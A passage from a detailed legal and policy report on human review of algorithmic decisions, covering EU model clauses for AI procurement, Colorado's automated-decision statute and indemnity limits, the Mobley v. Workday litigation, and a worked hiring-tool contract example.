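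Private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong decisions among all the denials is probably much lower. The figures also include denials in which software played no part. Still, they suggest that second reviewers often overturn decisions when asked to review them.

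They also show the weakness of the reply, because nobody appealed the other 2.8 million denials. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Review after a complaint may work well for those who ask, but it doesn't correct errors the first-line check missed in everyone else's cases. An applicant harmed by a pattern of bias may see nothing in her own case to complain about.

### Which legal requirements the evidence supports

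Laws rarely specify how to present a case to a reviewer. They mostly list qualities the reviewer must have, and the evidence that these qualities help reviewers catch errors is uneven.

| Requirement | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | Participants in both main experiments could choose freely, and biased advice still influenced them | Necessary, but not enough |
| Awareness of the system's bias | JRC participants who received a warning followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one | Tested, with a poor result |
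| Training | Explanations and practice did not teach people to disregard bad advice; a bias test beforehand had an uncertain effect | Mostly poor results for the kinds tested |
| Understanding the output | Explanations helped when they were easy to check | Some support |
| A judgment before seeing the output | Reduced over-reliance in several trials but failed in psychiatric risk assessment | Best support, with exceptions |
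| Access to further evidence | Neither main experiment gave reviewers useful facts that the software lacked | Not tested in these experiments |
| Independence from the first decision-maker | Neither main experiment included a second reviewer | Not tested in these experiments |

Before screening CVs, half of the University of Washington's participants took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that employers often use in courses on unconscious bias. They then chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often than the other half did, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test also differs from the training that Colorado's August draft described, which is closer to teaching a recruiter what payroll work involves.

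Reviewers may have less authority to override a system in practice than the experiments suggest, because participants in the experiments risked nothing by disagreeing with it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its software predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they could safely override the software only a few times.

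The best evidence that independence and access to records help reviewers catch errors is a single case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer then read the same records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The outside reviewer may have been more independent or just more careful, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered.

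None of these laws requires the best-supported measure, which is having reviewers record a judgment before they see the system's output. Colorado forbids reviewers from defaulting to the output but does not require anyone to hide it from them.

An employer can run its own test without waiting for better research. The logistics company could give two groups of recruiters the same forty old CVs, show the software's scores to only one group and compare the shortlists. At three minutes a CV, that would take each recruiter two hours. If the recruiters who saw the scores picked nearly the same people as the software and the others did not, the company would know that the scores largely determined its recruiters' final decisions.

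## European model clauses for buying AI systems

Reviewers can check a score against the reasons for it only if the software shows those reasons. That often depends on what the employer and the vendor agreed when the employer bought the tool. EU law already requires some of these terms to be in writing, and public buyers can use a set of model clauses for some of the others.

### The documents EU law already requires

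Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between a controller and its processor, so the logistics company needs one with the vendor of its screening tool. The contract must oblige the vendor to follow the company's documented instructions, to allow audits and to help the company, "insofar as this is possible", respond when people exercise their rights. Those rights include human intervention, so the vendor has to help if a rejected applicant asks for it. But if the tool keeps no record of how it reached a score, the vendor can plausibly reply that it has nothing to add.

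Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the vendor must also supply instructions for use, which the employer has to follow. The vendor writes these alone and may use them to tell recruiters to check low scores, but an employer that wants the vendor to help with the checking has to negotiate for it.

The AI Act requires another written agreement, between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, Article 25(4) requires them to agree what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. This applies to suppliers of AI models, tools, services and components, but not to those who release them publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Article 25(4) would cover the vendor's purchase of a language model to build the tool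 on, but not the logistics company's purchase of the tool, because the company is a deployer.

That agreement still affects the employer, because the vendor cannot pass on information it never received. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider that uses a model through an online interface usually cannot access the logs generated at the model's end. If the vendor bought access through an intermediary, it may have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr proposes that each supplier obtain the necessary information from its own supplier and pass it on. Article 25(4) largely does not address this, because it refers only to agreements with the provider itself.

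An employer can also become a provider, for example by creating an AI agent to sift CVs, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). It then needs its own agreements under Article 25(4). The company behind the original system must also cooperate with the employer. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. The company need not cooperate if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so an employer should read the terms of use before building anything.

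None of these documents specifies who will review a rejected application, what the reviewer will see, how soon the vendor must answer a question about an individual score, or who pays for the answer.

### From Amsterdam to the 2025 clauses

The EU clauses grew out of standard clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithmic systems before the AI Act existed. The Dutch lawyer Jeroen Naves developed a draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), while legislators were still negotiating the Act. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a pilot version in September 2023 and an update in March 2025. The Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is the full version of the update, and a "Light" version covers systems that are not high-risk.

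The Commission describes the clauses as a working document that does not reflect its official position. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* explains that no law requires a public body to use them, and that they bind a supplier only if the parties include them in a contract. Private buyers can adapt them.

The clauses are a schedule to a longer agreement, which has to cover payment, acceptance, applicable law and most questions of liability. They also leave out most GDPR duties. O'Connell stresses in *Beyond the Buzzwords* that buyers must meet those duties separately. The Commission's 2021 standard clauses for Article 28 contracts can cover some of them.

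According to the official commentary, quoted in Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, the clauses are "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". The clauses will be useful for longer because the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027.

### What the supplier promises

| Subject | What the supplier promises | What the buyer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Article 4) | Technical documentation and instructions for use at delivery, updated at least after every substantial modification | A description of the intended purpose |
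| Logs (Article 5) | Automatic recording of events, and a handover of the logs it controls when the contract ends | The optional right to see logs in real time, and a list of what to record for each score |
| Transparency (Article 6) | A system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Specific measures, in Annex E |
| Human oversight (Article 7) | A system that people can effectively oversee | Specific measures, in the optional Annex F |
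| Explanations (Article 14, optional) | Help with explaining the system's role in a decision and how it produced a particular output | The article itself, and a deadline |
| Audit (Article 20) | Proof of compliance on request, and cooperation with an audit once a year or after a substantial modification | The auditor's fee |
| Changes (several articles) | A new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Advance notice of other updates, and a right to test or refuse them |

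Article 7 of the model clauses repeats the five abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, including the power to override an output, along with the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate". It refers to "the following types of measures" but never lists them. The AI Act distinguishes measures built into the system from measures the deployer carries out, and a buyer needs to know about the second kind before it signs. For example, a council with two recruiters needs to know whether the supplier expects someone to read every rejected CV.

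Annex F contains only a prompt to describe the oversight measures. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". He argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most public buyers lack the expertise to fill in the annexes and will therefore accept whatever the supplier proposes. The criticism is strongest for accuracy, where the clauses leave the required levels to a blank annex. It is weaker for human oversight, because the five abilities bind the supplier even if Annex F stays empty.

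Sanchez-Graells also considers the 2025 update minor, but one change should help reviewers. The 2023 transparency clause concerned whether the buyer could "reasonably understand the system's functioning", while the new one concerns whether the buyer can interpret the output. A recruiter looking at a score of 58 needs to know what the score means more than how the system works.

The default rule on logs is poor for human review because the supplier hands them over only when the contract ends. If an applicant complains in the first year of a four-year contract, the council cannot wait three years for the records. The clauses also focus on recording events that may reveal a risk or lead to a substantial modification, so the logs may contain little about an ordinary rejection.

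The rules on changes have a similar weakness, because the supplier is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial. A modification is substantial only if the supplier's original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the clauses or changes the system's purpose. The supplier could install a new scoring model that ranks candidates quite differently, decide that the system still complies, and tell nobody in advance. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that buyers require an approval process for model updates and a notice to users when the system's behaviour changes.

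The Light version has nearly the same article on human oversight but no audit article. According to Oregon State Bar's comparison, it makes help with explanations standard, while the high-risk version makes it optional. A council buying a hiring tool therefore has to opt in to help that it would get automatically with a less risky product. The drafters may have relied on the AI Act's right to an explanation, but that right binds the deployer and gives the deployer no claim against the supplier.

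### An override button without the reasons

Suppose a city council uses the high-risk clauses to buy the screening tool, but leaves Annex F blank and deletes the optional article on explanations. The tool shows a score for each applicant and has a button that restores rejected applicants. When a rejected applicant for a payroll job asks for human intervention, the recruiter asks the supplier what lowered the applicant's score to 58. The supplier replies that the restore button works and that the model is confidential.

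The supplier has kept its promise that people can override the output. The council has a better argument that the supplier breached Article 6 and the part of Article 7 on interpreting the output correctly, because the recruiter can't tell whether the score of 58 reflects weak experience or a misread job title. The supplier can answer that a general guide to the scores is enough for interpretation, and that reasons for individual scores fall under Article 14, which the council chose to delete. The council probably has the stronger case if the tool shows only a number, but it would have to argue for its reading of the clauses.

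If the buyer had kept Article 14 of the model clauses, it would have had little to argue about, because that article obliges the supplier to provide all the information required to explain "how the AI System produced a particular output". An entry in Annex F requiring the screen to show the main factors behind each score would also have worked, and the recruiter would not have had to ask for them.

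Article 13 obliges the supplier to correct any breach immediately. If it does not, the council can audit the supplier under Article 20, record the defect in a report and set a reasonable deadline. A supplier that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law". However, the provision refers to breaches of "this article", so a supplier might argue that it covers only a failure to cooperate with the audit. Under Dutch law, default generally allows the buyer to claim damages and terminate the contract. The clauses set no penalty or price reduction and give no right to terminate, so a buyer outside the Netherlands should specify the consequences of a breach in the main agreement. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), an alternative set by a group of technology lawyers, has separate provisions on suspension and termination.

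Article 18 may also help the council, because it contains an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses or liability) for third-party claims over data protection infringements that result from using the system. Read literally, this could make the supplier pay when the council breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the breach happened because a recruiter never opened the CVs. Suppliers have good reason to negotiate an exception for the buyer's own mistakes.

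None of these remedies is quick enough for the applicant, whom the council must normally answer within a month. The council would do better to find the problem before paying, but the clauses treat the system as delivered when the supplier announces that it is ready, and they contain no acceptance test by the buyer. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an oversight function can be present but unusable, and recommend testing it in realistic scenarios with the people who will use it. They have not yet tried their proposals in a real procurement. Such a test can be cheap. For example, the council could give three recruiters ten old CVs, including one that describes payroll work as "remuneration officer", and accept the tool only if they can tell from the screen why that candidate scored badly.

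### What SCHUFA changes when the supplier sells scores

The council's recruiter has the CV and can judge the application again without the supplier's help, but a buyer of credit scores often has no access to the data behind them.

The model clauses do not deal with the duties a credit agency may have as a controller when it sells scores. Suppose a housing company buys payment reliability scores from such an agency. Like SCHUFA, the agency is a controller, so a processor's contract under Article 28 of the GDPR does not fit. If the housing company draws strongly on a score when it refuses a tenant, the agency needs its own legal ground under the SCHUFA ruling and may owe the tenant human intervention.

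The contract should therefore specify how far the housing company may rely on the score. If the agency wants to stay outside Article 22, it should ask the company to weigh payslips and references as well and to remain free to accept people with low scores. It should also ask for figures on how often the company accepts them. Collecting these figures is a risk, because the agency can then no longer claim not to know how its customer uses the scores. If the company turns away nearly every applicant with a low score, the agency has to change the arrangement or find a legal ground for it.

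If the company wants to reject everyone below a fixed score, both parties should assume that the score is the decision. A good review afterwards does not remove the need for a legal ground. None of Article 22's exceptions easily fits a credit agency, so in many cases the agency should not let its customers use a cut-off.

The parties also have to agree who answers a challenge. Suppose a tenant says that an unpaid debt of €1,900 belongs to someone else with the same name. The housing company decides whether to offer her the flat, but it cannot correct the agency's records. The contract could give the housing company two working days to forward her challenge and the agency ten to check the debt and recalculate the score. The housing company would then reconsider the refusal. That leaves some time before the GDPR's one-month limit. The tenant is not a party to the contract and may write to either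 company, so the staff of both need to recognise a challenge and know where to send it.

### "The customer makes the final decision"

Suppliers have a reason to include a clause stating that the customer makes the final decision, because it can help them in a dispute with the customer. If a council blames the supplier for a bad rejection, the supplier can point out that the council agreed to make its own decisions.

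Under the GDPR, whether a decision is solely automated depends on what people did, not on the clause, as Uber found in Amsterdam when it relied on its internal protocols. If the council's recruiter opens only the forty CVs with the highest scores, the clause is untrue of the other 360 applicants. The council and its supplier also cannot waive those applicants' rights by contract.

The clause does not take the tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category either. The supplier will still have to design the tool for human oversight. A contract that assigns the decision to a recruiter is not a good reason to withhold what the recruiter needs to make it.

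### Suppliers' objections

Schnurr's paper gives the fullest account of suppliers' concerns about sharing information. It is part of a series that Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others supported. Schnurr argues that broad requests from many customers are expensive to answer and can delay responses to legitimate ones. Performance data may help competitors, and details of security weaknesses may help attackers. Some suppliers might stop offering their products for high-risk uses if the duties are too uncertain.

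Schnurr proposes limiting requests to what a provider needs for a specific legal duty and matching the method of disclosure to the sensitivity of the information. Suppliers would publish general information, share more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and let a trusted third party check the most secret material. Article 25(5) of the AI Act expressly protects trade secrets when an original provider helps a new one, but it does not mention the supplier agreements in Article 25(4). For those agreements, the protection appears only in a recital.

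Suppliers have reason to worry about an optional paragraph of Article 14. It extends the duty to explain to the source code, the data sets and the reasons for choosing the model's parameters, and the buyer may disclose the necessary information to the people affected. But a recruiter can't do much with source code, so a buyer could delete that paragraph, keep the rest of Article 14 and lose little that a reviewer would use.

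The objection about cost is harder to dismiss because the supplier gets no extra fee for most of this work unless the parties agree otherwise. If 200 councils each ask about ten scores a year and each answer takes two hours, the supplier spends 4,000 hours a year on answers, which is more than two full-time employees' work. The supplier would probably save money by showing the main factors on the screen, since recruiters would have fewer questions. For audits, however, the buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds a breach.

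### Model terms, revisions and actual use

Article 25(4) of the AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for supplier agreements. Schnurr still treated these as a future project in June 2026, and the July amendment kept the word "may", so the AI Office does not have to recommend any. It does not appear to have published any since. The Commission does plan guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Model terms under Article 25(4) would mainly help a vendor deal with its own suppliers and would not replace the clauses between a vendor and a public buyer.

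The Commission's page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* still had the 2025 version in May 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have revised the clauses since the postponement. The text on human oversight needs little if any revision, because Article 14 of the Act has not changed.

There is little evidence of how many public bodies use the clauses. Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI* invites them to try the clauses and send feedback, but gives no figures. Oregon State Bar describes the clauses as increasingly influential in private contracts, but it cites law firms' recommendations, which don't show that buyers have adopted them. Hudig, Kallina and Singh (2026) interviewed buyers, suppliers and procurement experts in the UK and the EU for *It's Just a Wild, Wild West* and found that AI-specific approaches to procurement were still immature. Global Government Forum's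 *Buying AI* reports that suppliers' market power has left local governments unable to hold them to account or obtain important information. A small council's supplier may therefore refuse to sign the clauses.

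## American vendor contracts and Colorado's limits on indemnities

In Colorado, the wording of contracts, advertisements and usage policies helps determine whether the state's statute covers a tool and whether the tool's developer has any obligations to its customers. Such wording has less effect for a European supplier, which cannot exempt its hiring tool from the law by writing that the customer makes the final decision.

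Under section 6-1-1702 of the statute, a developer's duties depend on whether the tool was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" to materially influence consequential decisions. The vendor of the payroll screening tool sells it for ranking applicants, so it owes the logistics company full documentation. If the company had instead bought a general text-analysis product and used it to rank CVs on its own initiative, the seller would owe it no documentation.

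The verbs are alternatives, so one line in a contract may not be enough to protect a seller. If the contract for the text-analysis product forbids using it for employment decisions, but the salesperson's demonstration ranked ten CVs, the seller has still marketed it for hiring. The wording can also help a buyer. If the seller signs an order form that gives the purpose as shortlisting job applicants, the parties have contracted for that use, and the seller will find it hard to deny that it owes the documentation.

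### Chatbots and their makers' usage policies

A general-purpose chatbot stays outside the statute only if it is not intended for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using it for them. Barnes & Thornburg report that employers increasingly use tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in everyday recruiting, so AI companies' usage policies have some legal importance.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas included employment, housing, education, credit, insurance and medical care. A customer that broke the rules could lose access to OpenAI's services.

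Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 was more specific about the reviewer. A customer that used Anthropic's models for recommendations or decisions directly affecting people in fields such as employment, housing, insurance or finance had to disclose its use of AI and have a qualified professional in that field review the output before it became final. Anthropic applied these requirements only to output that reached consumers, so they may not have covered a ranking that only a recruiter saw. Anthropic could slow, suspend or end a customer's access if the customer broke the policy. Both companies revise their policies, so an employer should keep a copy of the version in force when it uses the product.

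Both policies allowed use of the output in hiring decisions once a person had reviewed it, whereas Colorado's exclusion requires a policy that prohibits using the output in a consequential decision at all. A ban on only unreviewed decisions probably doesn't meet that condition, because the statute also covers decisions that people make with software's help. An AI company could still argue that such a ban is close enough.

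The employer bears most of the consequences. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank four hundred CVs and interviews the top ten, the rejected applicants can probably ask for human review.

The policies also required much less than the review Colorado requires. OpenAI's policy did not define human review, and neither company gave the applicant a way to appeal. A recruiter who glanced at a ranking before sending rejection emails might have complied with OpenAI's policy, but an applicant in Colorado could still ask for a trained reviewer to consider her CV.

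### What a developer must give its customers

The table lists the developer's duties under section 6-1-1702, with details from the statute and the Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules.

| What the developer must provide | Further detail |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses | August draft: the types of consequential decision for which the tool is and is not intended |
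| Categories of training data, as far as known | August draft: enough detail to be meaningful, including whether the data are sensitive or biometric |
| Known limitations and risks, and when not to use the tool | August draft: an accurate picture of what to expect |
| Instructions for use, monitoring and human review | Statute: "where applicable" |
| Information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers | Statute: the developer must tell the deployer if it withholds any |
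| Notice of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to intended uses, limitations or risk mitigation | Statute: within a reasonable time |

Under the August draft, a developer could withhold information only if it was a trade secret or legally protected, and had to cite the legal authority for withholding it. A developer that withheld a trade secret still had to satisfy the statute without revealing the secret. For example, a vendor could keep its formula confidential but would have to explain that the tool handles foreign qualifications badly.

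A material update is one that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's relevant outputs or its intended use. Routine maintenance and minor bug fixes don't count. A developer can announce updates in public release notes, but it must also notify each deployer directly that it has published the notes. It must keep version identifiers, changelogs and copies of its notices for at least three years.

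The statute does not require notice before an update. If the vendor installs a new scoring model on 1 March and tells its customers on 20 March, a recruiter who reviews a complaint on 10 March could be using an explanation of the old model to interpret a score from the new one. An employer that wants advance notice, or time to test the new version, has to put that in the contract.

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask the deployer for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data it used, but the deployer has to supply these only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. The definition of human review has no such qualification, and the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output. An employer might argue that a review without the vendor's help is not commercially reasonable, but it would be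 better off with a contract that requires the vendor to provide the information.

The department's October draft made the vendor's help more important. According to Crenshaw, it required deployers to name the sources of personal data, including individual data brokers, schools and employers, and presumed that deployers knew which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this was unworkable for companies with complex supply chains and could expose trade secrets. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources, or at most the source that had supplied the data directly.

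The objection is reasonable for a broker several steps removed from the employer, because the employer may have no contract that lets it trace the data. It is less convincing for the vendor's own sources, because the employer could have asked the vendor for a list before buying the tool. An applicant who learns only that the tool used "public records" does not know where to correct a mistake.

### Companies that build on other companies' tools

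The vendor of a screening tool may have built it on another company's language model. The statute treats the maker of a component as a developer if the component was designed, marketed, configured or contracted for use in a covered tool. It exempts a maker that did not actually know its component had been integrated into such a tool. It also exempts an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company modifies the developer's product in a way that changes its intended use.

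In August the department proposed duties for a "midstream developer", a company that builds covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. The developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the component's documentation and make it available to its customers. The department's example was a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

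Mondaq explains that the October draft required an "integrating developer" to keep the earlier documentation, pass it on and write its own for the finished product. The integrating developer could rely on information from its supplier unless it actually knew the information was materially inaccurate or incomplete. The draft also clarified that an employer does not become a developer merely by configuring a purchased tool according to the developer's instructions.

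These rules cover passing on existing documentation, but a model's maker may not have to write any. A maker that sells a general-purpose model and has never marketed or contracted it for hiring owes the screening vendor nothing under section 6-1-1702. The vendor then has to do its own testing to find problems, such as the model misreading unfamiliar job titles. A screening vendor should therefore name hiring as the purpose in its contract with the maker. The maker may refuse to sign, but the vendor would then at least know not to rely on it for documentation.

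Employers can also obtain a reviewer by contract. Under the October draft, an employer could use an outside reviewer if the employer remained accountable and the contract protected individual decisions from the employer's influence. The employer could supervise how the reviewer ran the process but not press for particular outcomes, so a clause that cut the reviewer's fee whenever it reversed a rejection would plainly fail. The screening vendor is a poor choice of reviewer even if the rules allow it, because each reversal may be evidence against its own product.

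### How Colorado divides fault

Section 6-1-1707 applies when someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision materially influenced by covered ADMT. Developers and deployers can both be liable, and the court must assign each its share of the fault. The section does not let a claimant collect the whole award from either company (joint and several liability) unless existing law already permits it.

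The statute also restricts indemnities. It voids any clause that protects a developer or deployer from liability for damages that result from its own acts or omissions in breach of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. The rule covers a promise to pay for the other party's legal defence against such liability, and any clause that has the same effect under another name.

Suppose the logistics company's tool gives low scores to people who trained abroad, and a rejected applicant for the payroll job in Denver wins $200,000 for discrimination based on national origin. The vendor had never tested for the problem. The employer's recruiters had warned it twice about the scores, but it kept using a cut-off of 60 and refused to review the applicant's case. The court assigns 70% of the fault to the employer, which owes $140,000, and 30% to the vendor, which owes $60,000.

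| Promise in the contract | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The employer covers all the vendor's losses from claims about the tool | No, because it would make the employer pay the vendor's $60,000 |
| The vendor covers all the employer's losses from claims about the tool | No, because it would make the vendor pay the employer's $140,000 |
| Each party covers losses that its own fault causes the other | Probably |
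| The vendor covers the employer if the software infringes a patent | Yes |
| The vendor covers the employer's losses, other than discrimination damages, if it supplies information for a review late | Probably |
| The employer covers the vendor for a use that the vendor did not intend, market or contract for | Yes, if the vendor met its documentation duties |

The third promise is useful mainly when the parties settle. If the employer pays the applicant $200,000 before any court has divided the fault, it can use the clause to recover the vendor's share. The contract should specify who decides that share, because there will be no judgment to set it at 30%.

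The statute's wording leaves some doubt about whether a vendor can promise to cover an employer for harm the vendor caused. It refers to liability "resulting from the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions". Read very literally, that phrase could bar the promise, because the liability would result from a developer's acts. The better reading is that "own" refers to the party receiving the protection. Otherwise the rule would stop a vendor from paying for its own mistakes, which is the opposite of its apparent purpose.

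The first two promises may also fail more completely than the table suggests, because the statute voids "the provision", not just the part that exceeds its limits. If one sentence covers discrimination, patents and data breaches, a court might strike out the whole sentence, so a separate clause for each kind of claim is safer.

Whether the statute allows a cap on liability is a harder question. Suppose the contract limits what the vendor owes the employer to a year's fees, $15,000. The employer settles for $200,000, asks the vendor for $60,000 and receives $15,000. The employer could argue that the cap has the effect of holding the vendor harmless for the other $45,000. The vendor would reply that the statute otherwise preserves contract terms between businesses, and that the cap never prevented the applicant from suing the vendor for its full share. No court has decided the question, because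 the statute does not take effect until January 2027.

Colorado's ban on indemnities does not cover claims under federal law, but a broad indemnity may be unenforceable for those claims too. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property company pass all its liability under federal housing and disability law to its architect.

### Unintended uses and insurance

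The last promise in the table depends on an exception for developers. If the logistics company used the hiring tool to choose whom to lay off, and nobody had designed, documented or sold it for that, the vendor would not be liable under section 6-1-1707 for the resulting discrimination. The vendor could also enforce the company's indemnity, which might cover its legal costs or claims under other laws. The indemnity is enforceable only if the vendor complied with section 6-1-1702, so a vendor that neglected its documentation could lose it.

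The exception gives vendors a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. A vendor might document its tool as an aid for recruiters who independently read every CV. If an employer's recruiter then opens only the top forty, the vendor can argue that this was not the intended use and that its share of the fault should fall from 30% to nothing. If the tool's default screen hides everyone outside the top forty, the employer's best answer would be that the vendor configured it for exactly that use. Before signing, an employer should therefore compare any human review clause with its recruiters' actual work, because the clause could leave it with most of the risk.

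The statute does not stop anyone from buying insurance or claiming on it, so the vendor's insurer could pay the $60,000 and the employer's insurer the $140,000, subject to the terms of each policy. The contract can also require both companies to stay insured. This also helps protect the applicant, who might be unable to collect the vendor's share from the employer if the vendor went bankrupt without insurance.

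The ban on indemnities disadvantages small employers, which may want to buy a tool only if its vendor will cover every discrimination claim. They can still ask the vendor to cover its own share of the liability. But vendors usually write the standard contract, and without the ban a large vendor could make each customer pay for a bias that only the vendor could have found.

### Workday and liability as an employer's agent

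Workday sells recruitment and personnel software to large employers. It processed almost a million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are suing Workday rather than the employers that turned them down.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often within hours, according to Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers*. Federal discrimination laws apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, held that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to its software a task they traditionally did themselves,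 such as rejecting applicants. She reasoned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut discrimination law.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intends it to. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to reduce their enforcement of disparate impact law, but the order does not prevent private lawsuits like this one.

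In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed a nationwide collective action for applicants over forty, and in March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In the latest reported ruling, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) on 23 June and *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) a week later. These rulings let the case continue, but they do not establish that the tools discriminate or that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

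Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the applicants have since asked the court to certify a class covering age, sex, disability and race. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* says the applicants name three products, HiredScore Spotlight, Fetch and Candidate Skills Match. They argue that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers, so one trial could determine whether it discriminated.

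Workday calls the claims false. It told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control of hiring, and that it designs the tools for human oversight. A spokesman added that not every customer uses the AI features. Workday can argue that the tools did not affect all applicants in the same way if recruiters at one company read every application and those at another look only at the highest-scoring ones. The applicants can reply that a biased score puts the same people at a disadvantage wherever recruiters use it.

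A clause placing all responsibility on the buyer gives a vendor little protection when an applicant claims that it acted as the employer's agent. The applicant never signed the contract, and under Lin's reasoning the vendor's liability depends on what employers delegated to its software. The clause might help the vendor recover money from the buyer afterwards, but in Colorado it would be void to the extent that it made the buyer pay for the vendor's own violations of state discrimination law.

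A clause requiring the buyer's recruiters to review every application could be more useful to the vendor, because it supports the argument that the buyer never delegated the decision. The vendor would still need evidence that recruiters followed the clause. Its own logs may show that nobody opened 360 of the 400 CVs, and if the vendor kept renewing the contract after seeing those logs, the clause would be poor evidence that people made the decisions.

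## A worked contract for a hiring tool

Suppose the logistics company hires in Denver and Berlin, and its screening tool scores 2,000 applicants a year in each city. The company is negotiating a new contract with the vendor. The figures and clauses in this example are illustrative, and the clauses are not legal advice.

### How much reviewing each office has to do

In Denver, the company interviews 300 applicants and rejects 1,700. If 5% of those it rejects ask for a human review, it has to do 85 reviews. For each one, the reviewer has to read the CV and anything new the applicant has sent, look at what produced the score and write specific reasons. At 40 minutes each, the reviews take about 57 hours a year.

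In Berlin, the company doesn't want its rejections to be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a recruiter must assess all 2,000 applications before the company rejects anyone. A recruiter has ten minutes for each application, three to read the CV and seven to weigh it against the score and write a note. At that rate, the review takes about 333 hours, or nine weeks of one recruiter's time.

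The workloads differ because Colorado requires a review only when a rejected applicant asks for one, so the work there depends on how many people ask. The test under Article 22 is whether a person took part in each decision, so the work in Berlin depends on how many people apply. Berlin's recruiters spend a quarter as long on each case but have more than twenty times as many cases.

Neither office would gain much by copying the other. If the Berlin office let the tool reject people and reviewed only the complaints, it would need one of Article 22's grounds, and it could hardly argue that saving nine weeks of work made automation necessary. If the Denver office assessed every application itself, it might still have to provide reviews, because Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner finds no general exception for decisions that a person checks.

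The Denver estimate is also much less certain, because nobody yet knows how many rejected applicants will ask. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal its denials, and patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of theirs, but job applicants may behave differently.

| Share of rejected applicants who ask | Reviews a year in Denver | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 11 |
| 5% | 85 | 57 |
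| 12% | 204 | 136 |
| 29% | about 500 | about 333, the same as Berlin |

Crenshaw complained in October that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. CCIA had warned that review rights would overwhelm companies if they applied to routine operational matters as often as to hiring rejections. For hiring alone, 57 hours looks manageable, though the company must also send 1,700 explanatory notices.

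The difference in workload affects what the company needs from the vendor. A Berlin recruiter with ten minutes per application cannot email the vendor to ask about a score, so the explanation has to be on the screen. A Denver reviewer has 45 days and can wait a week for an answer.

### Clauses on using and overriding the tool

The European Commission's model clauses include a blank annex for human oversight measures. A buyer could fill it by adapting several of the clauses below.

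> *Permitted uses.* The Vendor supplies the tool to rank job applicants in Colorado and Germany. The Employer shall not use it for promotion, pay or dismissal without the Vendor's written agreement. In Germany, the tool shall not send a rejection until a recruiter has recorded a decision.

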